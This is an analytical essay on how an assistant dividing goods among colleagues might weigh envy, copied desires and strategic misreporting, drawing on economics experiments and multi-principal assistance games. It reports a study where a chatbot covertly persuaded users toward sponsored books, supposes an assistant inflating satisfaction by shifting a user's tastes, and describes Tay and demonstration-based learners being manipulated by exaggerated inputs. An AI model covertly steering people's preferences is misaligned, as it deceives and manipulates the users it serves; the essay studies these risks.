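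The argument fails under paternalism, because Ana may object when Ben gets the armchair he wants. It also fails under envy when benefits can't be moved between people. Y gives both Ana and Ben more than X does, but with an $e$ of 0.5 Ana still prefers X. If the assistant can divide Y's 17 units as it likes, mild envy no longer affects efficiency, because Ana prefers the larger total whenever her share is above about 7.67, and Ben also gains if he gets more than 6.

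Eden's paper is about social discounting, the practice of giving less weight to benefits the further in the future they occur. According to its title, altruism between generations is irrelevant to this. That is nearly true in a simple case of the earlier model, where each generation counts the next one's utility at 0.5. If society adds the full utilities of a finite number of generations, the first generation's benefit has a weight of 1, the second's 1.5, the third's 1.75 and the fourth's 1.875. The weights approach 2, so altruism hardly affects trade-offs between two generations in the distant future. It does affect trade-offs with the first generation, which has no predecessors in the model to care about it. If society counts only the first generation's utility, altruism is the sole reason to give the others any weight.

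The measures differ most in what the assistant has to know and in whose wishes it may end up overruling:

| Measure | Input | Hostile preferences | Unanimous wishes | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of full utilities | Utilities in common units | Reduce the weight of their target | Respected | Can give an envious person everything |
| Product of full utilities | Positive utilities with a meaningful zero | Earn a larger share | Respected | Verdict changes with the zero point |
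| Lowest full utility, then the next lowest | Fully comparable utilities | Let the worst-off person block gains | Respected | A tiny loss can outweigh any gain |
| Equal distribution each person finds as good | Full preferences | Can block gains but not win a larger share of a fixed total | Respected if everyone prefers larger equal shares | Undefined for strong envy |
| Decerf and Van der Linden, own bundles | Each person's ranking of their own bundles | Ignored | Respected if envy is mild and nobody is altruistic | Can overrule generosity |
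| Decerf and Van der Linden, whole distribution | Full preferences | Count | Respected | Verdict depends on the reference share |
| Fleurbaey and Van der Linden | Preferences about income and other species | Outside the model | Respected unless other species lose | Whoever cares most about other species decides |
| Segal and Zhou | Everyone's view of everyone's preferences | Count as far as members accept them | Can be overruled | A majority can correct away a minority's wishes |

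## What if people want things because others want them?

All the welfare measures discussed so far start from what people want, even if they then correct or ignore part of it. Imitation complicates that starting point, because one person's wants become the reason for another's.

Suppose the assistant has a painting and a sculpture to give away. Ana values the painting at 8 and the sculpture at 6. Without Ana's influence, Ben would value the painting at 2 and the sculpture at 6. The assistant gives Ana the painting and Ben the sculpture, so each has the item they like better.

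Then Ben notices how much Ana likes the painting, and he starts to want it too. He has no ill will toward her, so a filter for envy or spite would not remove his new wish. How the assistant should treat that wish depends on where it came from.

### Four reasons to want the painting

Ben may treat Ana's opinion as evidence. If she knows a lot about art and he doesn't, her enthusiasm suggests that the painting is better than he thought. Economists call this *social learning*. His new valuation is probably a better estimate of what the painting is worth to him, so the assistant should use it. But it shouldn't treat Ben's answer as independent evidence of the painting's quality, because he is relying on Ana's opinion.

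Ben may also want the painting simply because she wants it. The French thinker René Girard called this *mimetic desire*. According to *René Girard and the Mimetic Nature of Eating Disorders*, Girard believed that we mainly desire things because we see others desire them, so people can become rivals even when nothing is scarce. *Virtuous organizations* explains that he made an exception for natural needs such as food and shelter. Here Ben hasn't drawn any conclusion about the painting that the assistant could check. The assistant has to decide whether his desire should count for less because he copied it.

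A third possibility is that Ben wants the painting because Ana *has* it. *Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects* (Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues, 2014) uses the term *social utility* for cases where one person owning something changes what it is worth to another. Rivalry can cause this, but so can companionship, since two friends with the same investment can follow the news about it together. The assistant can't collect this kind of preference in advance, because it doesn't exist until someone has the painting.

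Finally, Ben may want to *conform*. He still likes the sculpture better but asks for the painting because he doesn't want to be the only one in the office with different taste. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people gave plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines after hearing a group do so. The assistant should therefore ask Ben in private. But if colleagues will see which item he takes home, his embarrassment still matters, and asking in private won't remove it.

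### Copying what Ana wants or what she has

Let $\lambda$ be the share of Ben's valuation that he copies from Ana, and let $b(x)$ be what item $x$ would be worth to him if he were left alone. Then

$$w_B(x) = (1-\lambda)\,b(x) + \lambda\,w_A(x)$$

The sculpture stays at 6, because both of them already value it at 6. The painting is worth $2 + 6\lambda$ to Ben, so he prefers it once $\lambda$ exceeds 2/3. The division that pleased both is then no longer envy-free. Swapping the items doesn't help, because Ana also prefers the painting.

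The sum of their benefits is still higher for the original division, at 14 compared with $8 + 6\lambda$ for the swap, unless Ben copies Ana completely, in which case the two are equal. So an assistant that only adds up benefits would make the same choice as before and might not notice that Ben is now dissatisfied.

Now suppose that Ben copies Ana's valuation of an item only while she has it. The table uses a $\lambda$ of 0.75.

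| What Ben copies | His values when Ana has the painting | His values when Ana has the sculpture | He is content when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Painting 2, sculpture 6 | Painting 2, sculpture 6 | Ana has the painting |
| What Ana wants | Painting 6.5, sculpture 6 | Painting 6.5, sculpture 6 | Ana has the sculpture |
| What Ana has | Painting 6.5, sculpture 6 | Painting 2, sculpture 6 | Never |

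In the last row, the assistant's allocation creates the preference it is supposed to satisfy. If the assistant asks Ben beforehand, he truthfully says he prefers the sculpture. Once Ana has the painting, he wants the painting. If the assistant swaps the items, he wants the sculpture back.

Foley's test asks whether Ben would want to change places with Ana, which gives a different answer from simply comparing the items. While Ana has the painting, Ben values it at 6.5, more than his sculpture. But if they traded, she would no longer have it, and its value to him would fall to 2. If he foresees this, he won't want to trade, and the division passes the test. An assistant dealing with this kind of imitation should therefore ask about whole allocations, including what the other person will have. It could also look for a second copy of the painting, which would be worth 6.5 to Ben as long as Ana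 kept hers.

### What the experiments can separate

The best-known experiment on imitated choices is Music Lab, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) describe in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They let 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others among eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

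A song's success varied more between the eight worlds than between groups who chose independently. If people simply downloaded what they already liked, the worlds should have had similar hits. Downloads were also more unequal in all eight worlds than they were without the counts. Both the variation and the inequality grew in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. The songs that did best among independent listeners rarely did badly elsewhere, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Salganik and colleagues conclude that under social influence, "markets do not simply aggregate pre-existing individual preferences."

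We can't tell from the downloads why people chose songs that were already popular. They may have trusted earlier listeners or wanted to like what others liked. Or they may have had time for only a few songs and started with the popular ones, in which case the counts affected what they heard rather than what they enjoyed.

Bursztyn and colleagues designed their experiment to separate two of these reasons. A Brazilian brokerage phoned 150 pairs of friends or relatives and offered them a new investment, with a minimum purchase of about half the typical client's monthly income. The brokers called one member of each pair first. If that person wanted to invest, a lottery decided whether they could, so some people wanted the investment but didn't get it. The brokers then called the other member.

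| What the second person heard | Number of people | Wanted to invest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the first person | 26 | 42% |
| The first person wanted to invest but lost the lottery | 24 | 71% |
| The first person wanted to invest and did | 28 | 93% |

Bursztyn and colleagues attribute the first increase to social learning and the second to social utility. The groups are so small that one person changes a percentage by about four points, and both increases are barely statistically significant (p = 0.043 and 0.044).

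The first increase could also include mimetic desire, since the second person had learned that a friend wanted the investment. But a follow-up survey suggests that learning explains much of it. Investors said that they had revised their opinion of the investment, and the effect was largest when the first person was financially sophisticated and the second wasn't. Someone who merely copies a friend's desires has no reason to care whether the friend understands finance. (The survey came at least seven months after the calls, and its questions pointed people towards these explanations.)

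Experiments on mimetic desire itself find a much smaller effect. In Lebreton, Kawa and colleagues' *Your goal is mine* (2012), participants watched short videos of everyday objects and rated how much they would like to have them. Each object came in two colours, and one of its videos showed someone's action aimed at it. The videos never showed the person's face, so participants couldn't see any sign of pleasure. They rated objects an average of 0.18 standard deviations higher when the video showed such an action.

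*Mimetic desire in autism spectrum disorder* (Forgeot d'Arc, Vinckier and colleagues, 2016) repeated the task with 20 autistic and 19 non-autistic adults. It used the 60 pairs of objects that had shown the largest effect in the original study, but the average effect was only 0.08 in each group. The researchers note that autistic people have differed from others mostly in situations where people adjust their behaviour to please or impress someone. If so, mimetic desire and conformity may be separate processes, although a study of 39 people could easily have missed a moderate difference.

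Participants may not need to see a person. In *Grasp and remember*, Kafkas, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed 74 students videos in which either a human or a robotic hand grasped some objects and left others alone. On a scale from 0 to 100, the students rated the grasped objects 48 on average and the others 45.7. The effect looked stronger for the human hand, but the difference between the hands wasn't statistically significant. If a robot's grasp has the same effect, the effect may come from the attention an object receives rather than from anyone's desire for it.

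So the evidence that people learn from others and want what others have is much stronger than the evidence for Girard's claim that we mainly want what others want. A shift of 0.08 or 0.18 standard deviations could decide between two colours of the same mug, but it is unlikely to raise Ben's 2 to a 6.5.

### One opinion counted four times

Suppose the office can buy either the painting or the sculpture for its lobby, and Cara and Dan have the same tastes as Ben. If nobody copies anyone, the painting has a total value of $8 + 3 \times 2 = 14$ and the sculpture has 24. If Ben, Cara and Dan each copy three quarters of their valuation from Ana, the painting's total rises to $8 + 3 \times 6.5 = 27.5$ and it wins, with all four in favour.

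Ana's original opinion now has a weight of 3.25 in the total, and the others' original opinions 0.25 each. If the others copy only 60 percent of their valuations from her, the painting still has the higher sum, at 24.8, although three of the four prefer the sculpture.

Whether this is a mistake depends on why they copy her. If they are learning from her, the assistant has one expert's judgment repeated three times, and their agreement doesn't make her any more likely to be right. If the copying is mimetic, each of them may really enjoy the painting more, and it is reasonable to count that enjoyment four times. But it all depends on Ana, so if she grew tired of the painting and her valuation fell to 2, the total would fall from 27.5 to 8. If the others were only conforming, they didn't want the painting themselves, and the assistant was wrong to count their valuations as preferences.

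The result can also depend on whom the assistant asks first, even when everyone's original tastes are the same. Suppose everyone else hears the first answer and moves their own valuation three quarters of the way toward it. If Ana speaks first, the painting wins 27.5 to 24. If Ben speaks first, Ana's valuation of the painting falls to 3.5, the others stay at 2, and the painting loses 9.5 to 24.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested something similar with 12,207 participants in another online music market. They reversed the popularity ranking, so newcomers saw unpopular songs listed as hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. An assistant that shows people the votes so far runs the same risk, even if the votes are genuine. It can avoid this by collecting everyone's answers before showing any of them.

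Asking people privately doesn't help if they have already influenced one another, and in an extreme case there may be no preferences to collect. If Ana also copied Ben, and each copied the other completely, any matching valuations would satisfy the equations, so both could value the painting at 8 or both at 2. If at least one of them keeps some taste of their own, the equations have only one solution. With half of each valuation copied, for example, Ana values the painting at 6 and Ben at 4. But these numbers change whenever someone joins the office or stops talking to a colleague.

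### When the assistant is the influence

Ben can also pick up preferences from the assistant. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people who often read e-books to choose one to keep. They randomly labelled a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With a search engine that moved the sponsored books up the list, 22.4 percent of people chose a sponsored book, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot tried to persuade people to choose a sponsored book, 61.2 percent did.

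Placing sponsored books first in the chat, without persuasion, had little effect (26.8 percent). With a warning and a "Sponsored" label, the rate was 55.5 percent, not significantly lower than without them. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, the rate fell to 40.7 percent, but only about one person in seven noticed any bias.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied unintended influence. In two experiments, they asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who talked to the AI would choose an AI in future, compared with 45.5 percent of those who talked to a person.

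That difference doesn't mean the AI won many people over. Judging by the group sizes in the paper, about 68 percent of the first group and 62 percent of the second had chosen AI to begin with. So talking to an AI left the share choosing AI almost unchanged, while talking to a person lowered it by about 17 points. An assistant could influence preferences here just by deciding whom people talk to.

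Their longer study is better evidence of a shift towards AI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The participants' preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

AI can also make people's choices more alike without changing anyone's taste. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o pairs of Facebook pages that a user already followed and asked it to pick one from each pair. On average, it picked more popular pages than random choice would have. When given more information about the user, it favoured popular pages less but covered a narrower range of topics. In a second study, 348 people chose films, books or podcasts for themselves. An agent given information about them made more unusual choices than they did, while a generic agent made more mainstream ones.

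The second study also had people make their own choices from a catalogue sorted by AI recommendations. The sorting made almost no difference to how unusual or varied their choices were. The risk of uniformity therefore seems greater when people let an agent choose for them. But if Ben copies what his colleagues have, and generic agents chose it for them, the agents' choices could still change what he wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites research in which recommender systems made people's consumption more similar over time without making them more satisfied.

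Other preferences seem more stable. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people reread instructions they had written about 22 months earlier for how an AI should behave, and 92 percent agreed that these still represented their preferences. But people easily agree with their own earlier answers, and the instructions were general principles. A person could hold the same principles for years and still let a chatbot make specific choices for her, such as which book to read next.

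### Which version of Ben should the assistant serve?

One reply is that the assistant should use only uninfluenced preferences. In the example, it would set $\lambda$ to zero and give Ben the sculpture. This stops Ana's opinion from counting more than once, but it leaves Ben with an item he now likes less than the painting, and it ignores anything he has learned from her. It also assumes that his original scores of 2 and 6 were uninfluenced. He may have got his taste for sculpture from a teacher, and if Girard is right, few desires beyond basic needs would count as uninfluenced.

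Another reply is to use informed preferences, similar to Harsanyi's "true" preferences. The assistant could tell Ben what Ana knows about the painting without mentioning who wants it. Suppose his valuation rises from 2 to 3, and then to 6.5 when he hears that she likes it. The first increase comes from the facts and should count. The second comes from knowing Ana's preference, but it might still include learning about the painting if he trusts her judgment more than any description.

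Information may also fail to undo an influence. In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues let people exchange their book for a dollar, and about a third kept it. They then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the exchange again. In the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by only about five percentage points, so roughly one keeper in seven changed their mind. The others may have come to like their book, or may not have cared much which one they had. Either way, a test based on informed preferences would accept most of the chatbot's influence.

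The third reply is to accept influence as normal. Tan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a preference isn't defective just because it has a history. Parents, teachers and friends all change what we want, and we would be worse off if they didn't. This reply seems right for most of what Ben learns from his colleagues, but it goes too far if it also covers every influence the assistant has on him.

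Suppose the assistant tells Ben about a collector who values the sculpture at 10, and Ben's own valuation moves three quarters of the way towards that figure, from 6 to 9. The total rises from 14 to 17, although nobody has received anything new. For an assistant that maximises satisfaction, this is easier than buying a second painting. Ben is better off by the preferences he has now, but not by the ones he had before.

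The assistant could avoid rewarding itself for this by judging its attempts to influence people against the preferences they had beforehand. Ben's friends could still change his taste, and the assistant could still give him facts when he asked for them. But it would get no credit for introducing him to music that he would never have asked for and came to love.

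## Can these preferences be measured, and will people report them truthfully?

The assistant can judge its own influence by people's earlier preferences only if it has a record of them. Most of the rules discussed so far require similar information, and some also require a measure of how strongly Ana minds Ben's gains. In the running example, she prefers X once her $e$ exceeds 0.25, and X has the higher sum of full utilities once $e$ exceeds 1.25. Experiments give a rough idea of where real people fall between those two numbers.

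### How much people mind being behind

In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed what has become the most influential formula for this purpose. For two people it is

$$U_A = w_A - \alpha \max(w_B - w_A,\, 0) - \beta \max(w_A - w_B,\, 0)$$

Ana loses $\alpha$ for each unit by which Ben is ahead of her and $\beta$ for each unit by which she is ahead of him. In larger groups, she compares herself with everyone else, and the formula averages her losses over all of them.

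Fehr and Schmidt assume that $\beta$ is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than $\alpha$. At a $\beta$ of 0.5, someone who is ahead doesn't care whether she keeps a dollar or gives it to the other person. At 1, she would be willing to throw a dollar away to shrink her lead, which they find implausible. They set no upper limit on $\alpha$. A person with an $\alpha$ of 4 would give up a dollar to cost someone ahead of her $1.25. The model leaves out people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist but hardly affect the outcomes of the games in the paper.

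Their original numbers are assumptions, chosen to fit how people behave in the ultimatum game:

| $\alpha$ | Share of people | Smallest share of the money they accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | Any positive offer |
| 0.5 | 30% | 25% |
| 1 | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 10% | 44% |

The assumed value of $\beta$ is 0 for 30 percent of people, 0.25 for another 30 percent and 0.6 for the rest. The averages are 0.85 for $\alpha$ and about 0.32 for $\beta$.

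Many researchers have since estimated the two parameters from people's choices. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles. The average $\alpha$ was 0.467 (95 percent interval 0.302 to 0.642), and the average $\beta$ was 0.331 (95 percent interval 0.266 to 0.396). So the original guess was about right for $\beta$ and too high for $\alpha$.

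Estimates of $\alpha$ vary widely around the average. The median is only 0.12, and 57 of the 145 estimates are zero or negative. The mean is 0.63 in games, where a person's earnings also depend on what others do, but 0.12 when people simply choose between distributions. Nunnari and Pozzi take this difference as support for the view that $\alpha$ reflects reciprocity in games, since a responder who rejects a low offer may be punishing the proposer for making it.

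We need the thresholds for a dislike of being behind to compare these numbers with the running example. Those thresholds are $1/3$ and $5/3$ instead of 0.25 and 1.25. Ana's utility under X is 6 for any value of her $\alpha$.

| Estimate of $\alpha$ | Value | Ana's utility under Y | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt's assumed average | 0.85 | 4.45 | X |
| Mean in games | 0.63 | 5.11 | X |
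| Meta-analytic average | 0.467 | 5.60 | X |
| The same, corrected for publication bias | 0.340 | 5.98 | X, barely |
| Mean in individual choices | 0.12 | 6.64 | Y |

An average person in Ana's place is therefore close to indifferent, and we can't tell from the evidence which plan she would prefer. The last row may be the most relevant if the assistant simply presents two plans, while the games may be a better guide if Ana thinks that Ben lobbied for Y. All the averages are well below the second threshold of five thirds, so the sum of full utilities is higher under Y in every case. This remains true if Ben dislikes being ahead. With a $\beta$ of 0.331, he loses about one unit under Y, which lowers the second threshold for Ana's $\alpha$ to about 1.34, still above all the averages.

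Averages are also a poor guide to the preferences of any one person in Ana's position. One study in the meta-analysis sorted people into three types. About 88 percent had a slightly negative $\alpha$, meaning they were glad when someone ahead of them gained, and 12 percent had an $\alpha$ of 0.437. The 12 percent would choose X, but someone with the average $\alpha$ of −0.042 would not.

The second threshold has a deeper problem. As long as Ben is level or ahead, Fehr and Schmidt's formula can be rewritten as

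$$U_A = (1+\alpha)\left(w_A - \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,w_B\right)$$

This is the running example's formula with an $e$ of $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, multiplied by $1+\alpha$. An $\alpha$ of one third corresponds to an $e$ of 0.25, so both formulas give the same condition for Ana to prefer X. If her $\alpha$ is 2, $e$ is two thirds and Ana makes the same choices under either formula, but the sum of utilities is higher for X under Fehr and Schmidt's formula (12 against 11) and higher for Y under the running example's (10.33 against 8). The multiplier changes the units of Ana's utility, and no experiment on her choices can show which units are right.

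### Relative income and burnt money

Surveys ask about relative standing more directly. In *Is more always better?*, Solnick and Hemenway (1998) asked people to choose between two imaginary worlds. In one, you have twice as much as other people. In the other, you have twice as much as in the first but less than everyone else. According to Harvard Magazine, 257 students, staff and faculty at Harvard's School of Public Health received the 12-question survey, and 48 percent chose the world with less income and higher standing.

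We can turn this into a rough value for $e$. Suppose you get 50 and others get 25 in one world, and you get 100 and others get 200 in the other. Under the running example's formula, you would choose the poorer world if $50 - 25e$ exceeds $100 - 200e$, which requires an $e$ above about 0.29. Taken literally, about half the respondents would also choose X.

There are good reasons not to take these answers literally, because the choice has no real consequences for respondents and people can want high standing for practical reasons rather than out of envy. The answers also vary with the good. The blog post *Mea Culpa* quotes a survey of a random sample in Sweden in which people cared a lot about relative income and cars, but not about relative leisure or car safety. If that holds in offices, Ana may mind Ben's higher pay more than his extra day off.

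*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* makes a broader criticism. It argues that answers depend on how the survey is designed and what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show an interest in real income. The point about surveys is fair, but the point about choices proves less than it seems to. Someone who accepts a better-paid job usually leaves her neighbours' incomes unchanged, so she would accept it even if she had steady envy.

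Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, let people actually change other people's incomes. As Reason (2002) describes the design, groups of four started with nearly equal amounts of money and played a computerised gambling game, during which two of the four openly received extra cash. Each player could then anonymously "burn" other players' money by giving up some of their own. According to innovations-report's *New Research Shows Just How Much We Hate Winners*, 62 percent did so.

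The researchers varied the price of burning. They expected people to stop once destroying one unit cost 0.25, but UniSci reports that even this price did little to deter them. Ana faces the same ratio when she chooses X, since she gives up one unit and Ben gets four fewer. Taken at face value, the result implies that most of the players had an $e$ above 0.25.

However, a dislike of being behind doesn't explain the burning well. In a group of four, Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives each comparison only a third of the weight, so a player would burn at a price of 0.25 only if her $\alpha$ were above 3. In their own distribution, a tenth of people have an $\alpha$ that high. UniSci adds that the players who gained most in the betting stage burned rich and poor alike. The formula can't explain this, because it predicts that people who are ahead will want to shrink their lead. Disadvantaged players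 mostly targeted those whose windfalls they considered undeserved, and the abstract of the published version by Zizzo and Oswald notes that what people deserve didn't depend only on who had more.

Players may also have burned money because they expected others to burn theirs. In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo removed much of this motive by carrying out only one randomly chosen person's decisions. If Ana's decisions count in this version, nobody else's do, so she has nothing to retaliate against. Almost half the participants still burned money, and they eliminated about 23 percent of the others' earnings.

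Some people who destroy other people's money in experiments may do so because the experiment seems to invite it. In *A simple stress test of experimenter demand effects*, Fleming and Zizzo (2015) let people destroy coupons they had just received themselves, and about one in three did, which envy can't explain.

The wording also matters. In the simple money-burning tasks of *Reference Point Effects in Antisocial Preferences*, people burned more when they were ahead of their victim than when they were behind, and they were especially likely to burn money when both had the same amount. These effects reversed when the same tasks involved creating money for the other person instead of destroying it. So Ana's answer may depend on whether the assistant describes X as taking four units from Ben or Y as giving him four.

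These experiments are good evidence that many people don't fit the self-sufficiency assumption. A review that Fehr co-wrote describes purely self-interested subjects as a minority. The evidence is much weaker on how large any one person's $e$ is, so an assistant that needs a number for Ana would have to get it from her.

### What Ana's choices can reveal

When Ana chooses between X and Y, both her part and Ben's change, so her choice reveals only her full preference. To find out what she wants for herself, the assistant can keep Ben's part fixed and vary hers. If her preferences are separable, as in Mori's model, these choices reveal her self-regarding utility.

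The assistant can then measure her envy in the same units. Starting from 6 units each, it raises Ben's benefit to 10 and asks how much Ana would need to be as content as before. If her $e$ is 0.5, she would need 8, two more units to make up for Ben's extra four, because $8 - 0.5 \times 10 = 6 - 0.5 \times 6$.

But Ana would also ask for 8 if she had an $\alpha$ of 1 and no spite. To tell the two explanations apart, the assistant can start from 10 units each and ask whether she would give up two of hers so that Ben falls to 6. She is indifferent if her $e$ is 0.5, but refuses if she only dislikes being behind, because she and Ben start out equal.

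If the assistant wrongly assumes separability, it can mistake envy for risk aversion. Suppose Ana has an $\alpha$ of 1, doesn't mind being ahead, and has no aversion to risk. The assistant offers her either a certain benefit of 6 or a coin toss between 2 and 10. If Ben has nothing, she is indifferent. If Ben has 6, a result of 2 would leave her four units behind, with a utility of −2, so the toss gives her an average utility of 4. She would accept a certain benefit of 5 in its place, since being one unit behind Ben also gives her a utility of 4. An assistant that tests her only while Ben has 6 would conclude that she dislikes risk, and might give her safe but dull hours for years. It can catch the mistake by repeating the question with a different benefit for Ben.

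Sometimes the assistant can't ask such questions, as when three people share three desks and nobody can change desks without someone else moving too. It can ask Ana to imagine a fourth desk, but then it is relying on what she says.

The assistant could also learn from Ana's choices instead of asking her. Max Kleiman-Weiner and co-authors published a model in 2017 that infers from behaviour how much weight people give one another. The basic idea is to compare how well different caring coefficients predict the choices. Suppose Ana sometimes chooses the worse plan by mistake, but the odds are about 2.7 to 1 that she picks the better one when its utility for her is one unit higher. Plan Y is better by one unit if her $e$ is 0, and plan X is better by one unit if it is 0.5. An assistant that initially finds the two values equally likely would be 73 percent confident in 0.5 after seeing her choose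 X once, and 95 percent confident after seeing her choose it three times.

That confidence depends on knowing how much Ana herself benefits from Y. If Y includes an early shift that she hates, it might be worth 5 to her instead of 7. She would then prefer X by one unit without any envy, and the assistant would see the same choices. Offering her the choice between X and Y again wouldn't distinguish the two explanations. The assistant could distinguish them by offering her Y's hours while Ben stays at 6, because she would accept if her objection was envy and refuse if it was the early shift.

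### The reflection problem

An assistant might also look for patterns across many offices, for example to learn whether people want flexible hours because their colleagues do. This runs into what the economist Charles Manski called the *reflection problem*. Let $z_i$ be a person's own reason for wanting flexible hours, such as having young children, and let $y_i$ be how much that person wants them:

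$$y_i = z_i + c\,\bar z + \lambda\,\bar y$$

The bars denote office averages. The coefficient $c$ is the effect of colleagues' circumstances. For example, if many of Ana's colleagues have young children, she may have to cover for them in the evenings. The coefficient $\lambda$ is the effect of what colleagues want, which includes imitation.

Averaging the equation over everyone in the office gives $\bar y = \bar z\,(1+c)/(1-\lambda)$. The average wish is thus a fixed multiple of the average circumstance, like a reflection that moves exactly as the person does. Substituting it back leaves

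$$y_i = z_i + \frac{c+\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,\bar z$$

We can estimate the fraction from the data, but not its two components. A fraction of 1 could mean that people respond only to their colleagues' circumstances ($c = 1$, $\lambda = 0$) or only to their colleagues' wishes ($c = 0$, $\lambda = 0.5$), and both explanations fit the data equally well. A third possible explanation is that people in the same office want the same thing because they share a bad manager.

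The explanations lead to different predictions about the effect of a change. Suppose a new tool directly reduces everybody's wish for flexible hours by one unit without changing anyone's family. If people respond only to circumstances, the average falls by one. If half of each colleague's wish passes on to others, it falls by two. Even with a large data set, an assistant that must decide how much of Ben's wish is a copy of Ana's therefore needs a change that directly affects one person's wishes and nothing else, like the lottery in the Brazilian investment experiment, which separated wanting an investment from having it.

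### Reasons to lie

So far Ana has answered honestly, but she may have a reason not to. Suppose her true $e$ is 0.5 and the assistant adds up full utilities. If she reports 0.5, Y wins by 12 to 9. If she reports 1.3, the totals become 4.2 for X and 4 for Y, so the assistant chooses X, which she prefers. The lie raises her true utility from 2 to 3 and lowers Ben's by four.

Kind people also have a reason to lie, by understating how much they care about others. When Ana had a caring coefficient of +0.5, she lost a parking space she would rather have kept, so she does better by hiding her affection for Ben. An assistant that adds reported full utilities will tend to receive reports of more envy and less kindness than people feel.

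The assistant could stop both lies by ignoring everything that people report about others. But Ana still wants X, and she can get it by misreporting her own benefit. The assistant will choose X if she claims that its hours are worth over four units more to her than Y's, for instance 6 against 1. Her envy then looks like a dislike of certain hours, which no filter for hostile preferences would catch. Ben can exaggerate too, and so can people who have no feelings about one another but want the same parking space.

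Economists often deal with exaggeration by charging for it. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, a self-regarding person can't gain by bidding anything other than what the item is worth to her. Envy undermines this solution. Suppose the parking space is worth 6 to Ana and 10 to Ben, and both bid honestly. Ben gets it for 6 and gains 4, which costs Ana 2 if her $e$ is 0.5. If she bids 9, Ben still wins but gains only 1, and she loses only 0.5. The payment was supposed to make her honest, and she uses it to hurt him. (She takes a risk, since she would have to buy the space if Ben's bid turned out to be lower than hers.)

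### Teaching a robot that serves several people

AI researchers have studied a version of this problem in which people show the machine what they want instead of telling it. In an *assistance game*, a robot acts for one person whose payoffs it doesn't know. Since both want the same outcome, the person has good reason to teach the robot well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this to a robot that acts for several people. A second paper with the same main title (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) develops the idea further.

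In the version they analyse most closely, each person has a private reward function and gives the robot a demonstration (a sequence of actions). The robot observes all the demonstrations and then acts to maximise some combination of everyone's true rewards, such as their sum or the lowest of them. Each person chooses the demonstration that will lead the robot to do what is best for that person, so the game is no longer fully cooperative. Rewards depend on the state of the world, so the definition allows Ana's reward to depend on what happens to Ben.

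Suppose the assistant learns the office temperature by averaging what people set the thermostat to. Ana wants 22 degrees and Ben sets 18. If Ana sets 22, the average is 20, but she can raise it to 22 by setting 26. Ben could then bring it down to 18 by setting 10. Fickinger and colleagues show that people can manipulate a common family of learning methods in the same way. These methods infer a reward function whose optimal behaviour matches the average of the demonstrations, so each person can work out how far to exaggerate. Fickinger and colleagues also give an algorithm that does this calculation quickly, even in complicated settings.

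Their real example is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 that learned from the messages people sent it. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments, partly by feeding it inputs far more extreme than normal conversation, much like Ana's 26 degrees.

Replacing the learning method wouldn't solve the problem. Both papers apply a theorem by Allan Gibbard to *straightforward* rules, under which everyone has a best strategy regardless of what the others do. Apart from some special cases, any such rule must limit the possible outcomes to two, let one person choose from a given set, or pick at random between rules of these kinds. A vote between X and Y, with a coin toss if Ana and Ben disagree, is straightforward because neither can gain by voting against their own preference. Adding utilities isn't straightforward even with two plans, because the sum also depends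 on how strongly people say they feel.

### When lying has a price

Gibbard's theorem assumes that people care only about what the robot does afterwards, but real demonstrations often have consequences of their own. If Ana has to sit in the office at 26 degrees while she teaches the assistant, lying makes her physically uncomfortable. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay would have avoided its trouble if it had learned from people's work accounts, where a profane message has bad consequences for the sender.

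Suppose Ana and two colleagues vote on three plans, which are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to her. One colleague has voted for her second choice and the other for her third. If she votes honestly, the three plans tie, and a random draw gives her 0.33 on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4, so she does better by lying. Now suppose each person must first live with the plan they voted for, in a trial as long as the final period. Ana then gets $0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83$ if she votes honestly, compared with $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$ if she lies. With the trial, the share of all possible preferences that give a voter a reason to lie falls from one third to one ninth in this type of vote.

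The *bandit* setting in the earlier paper, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), spreads such a trial over many turns. Each plan is an arm that someone can pull. People know how much each arm is worth to them, but the robot sees only which arm they choose. The robot first lets everybody take turns pulling arms, then commits to one arm.

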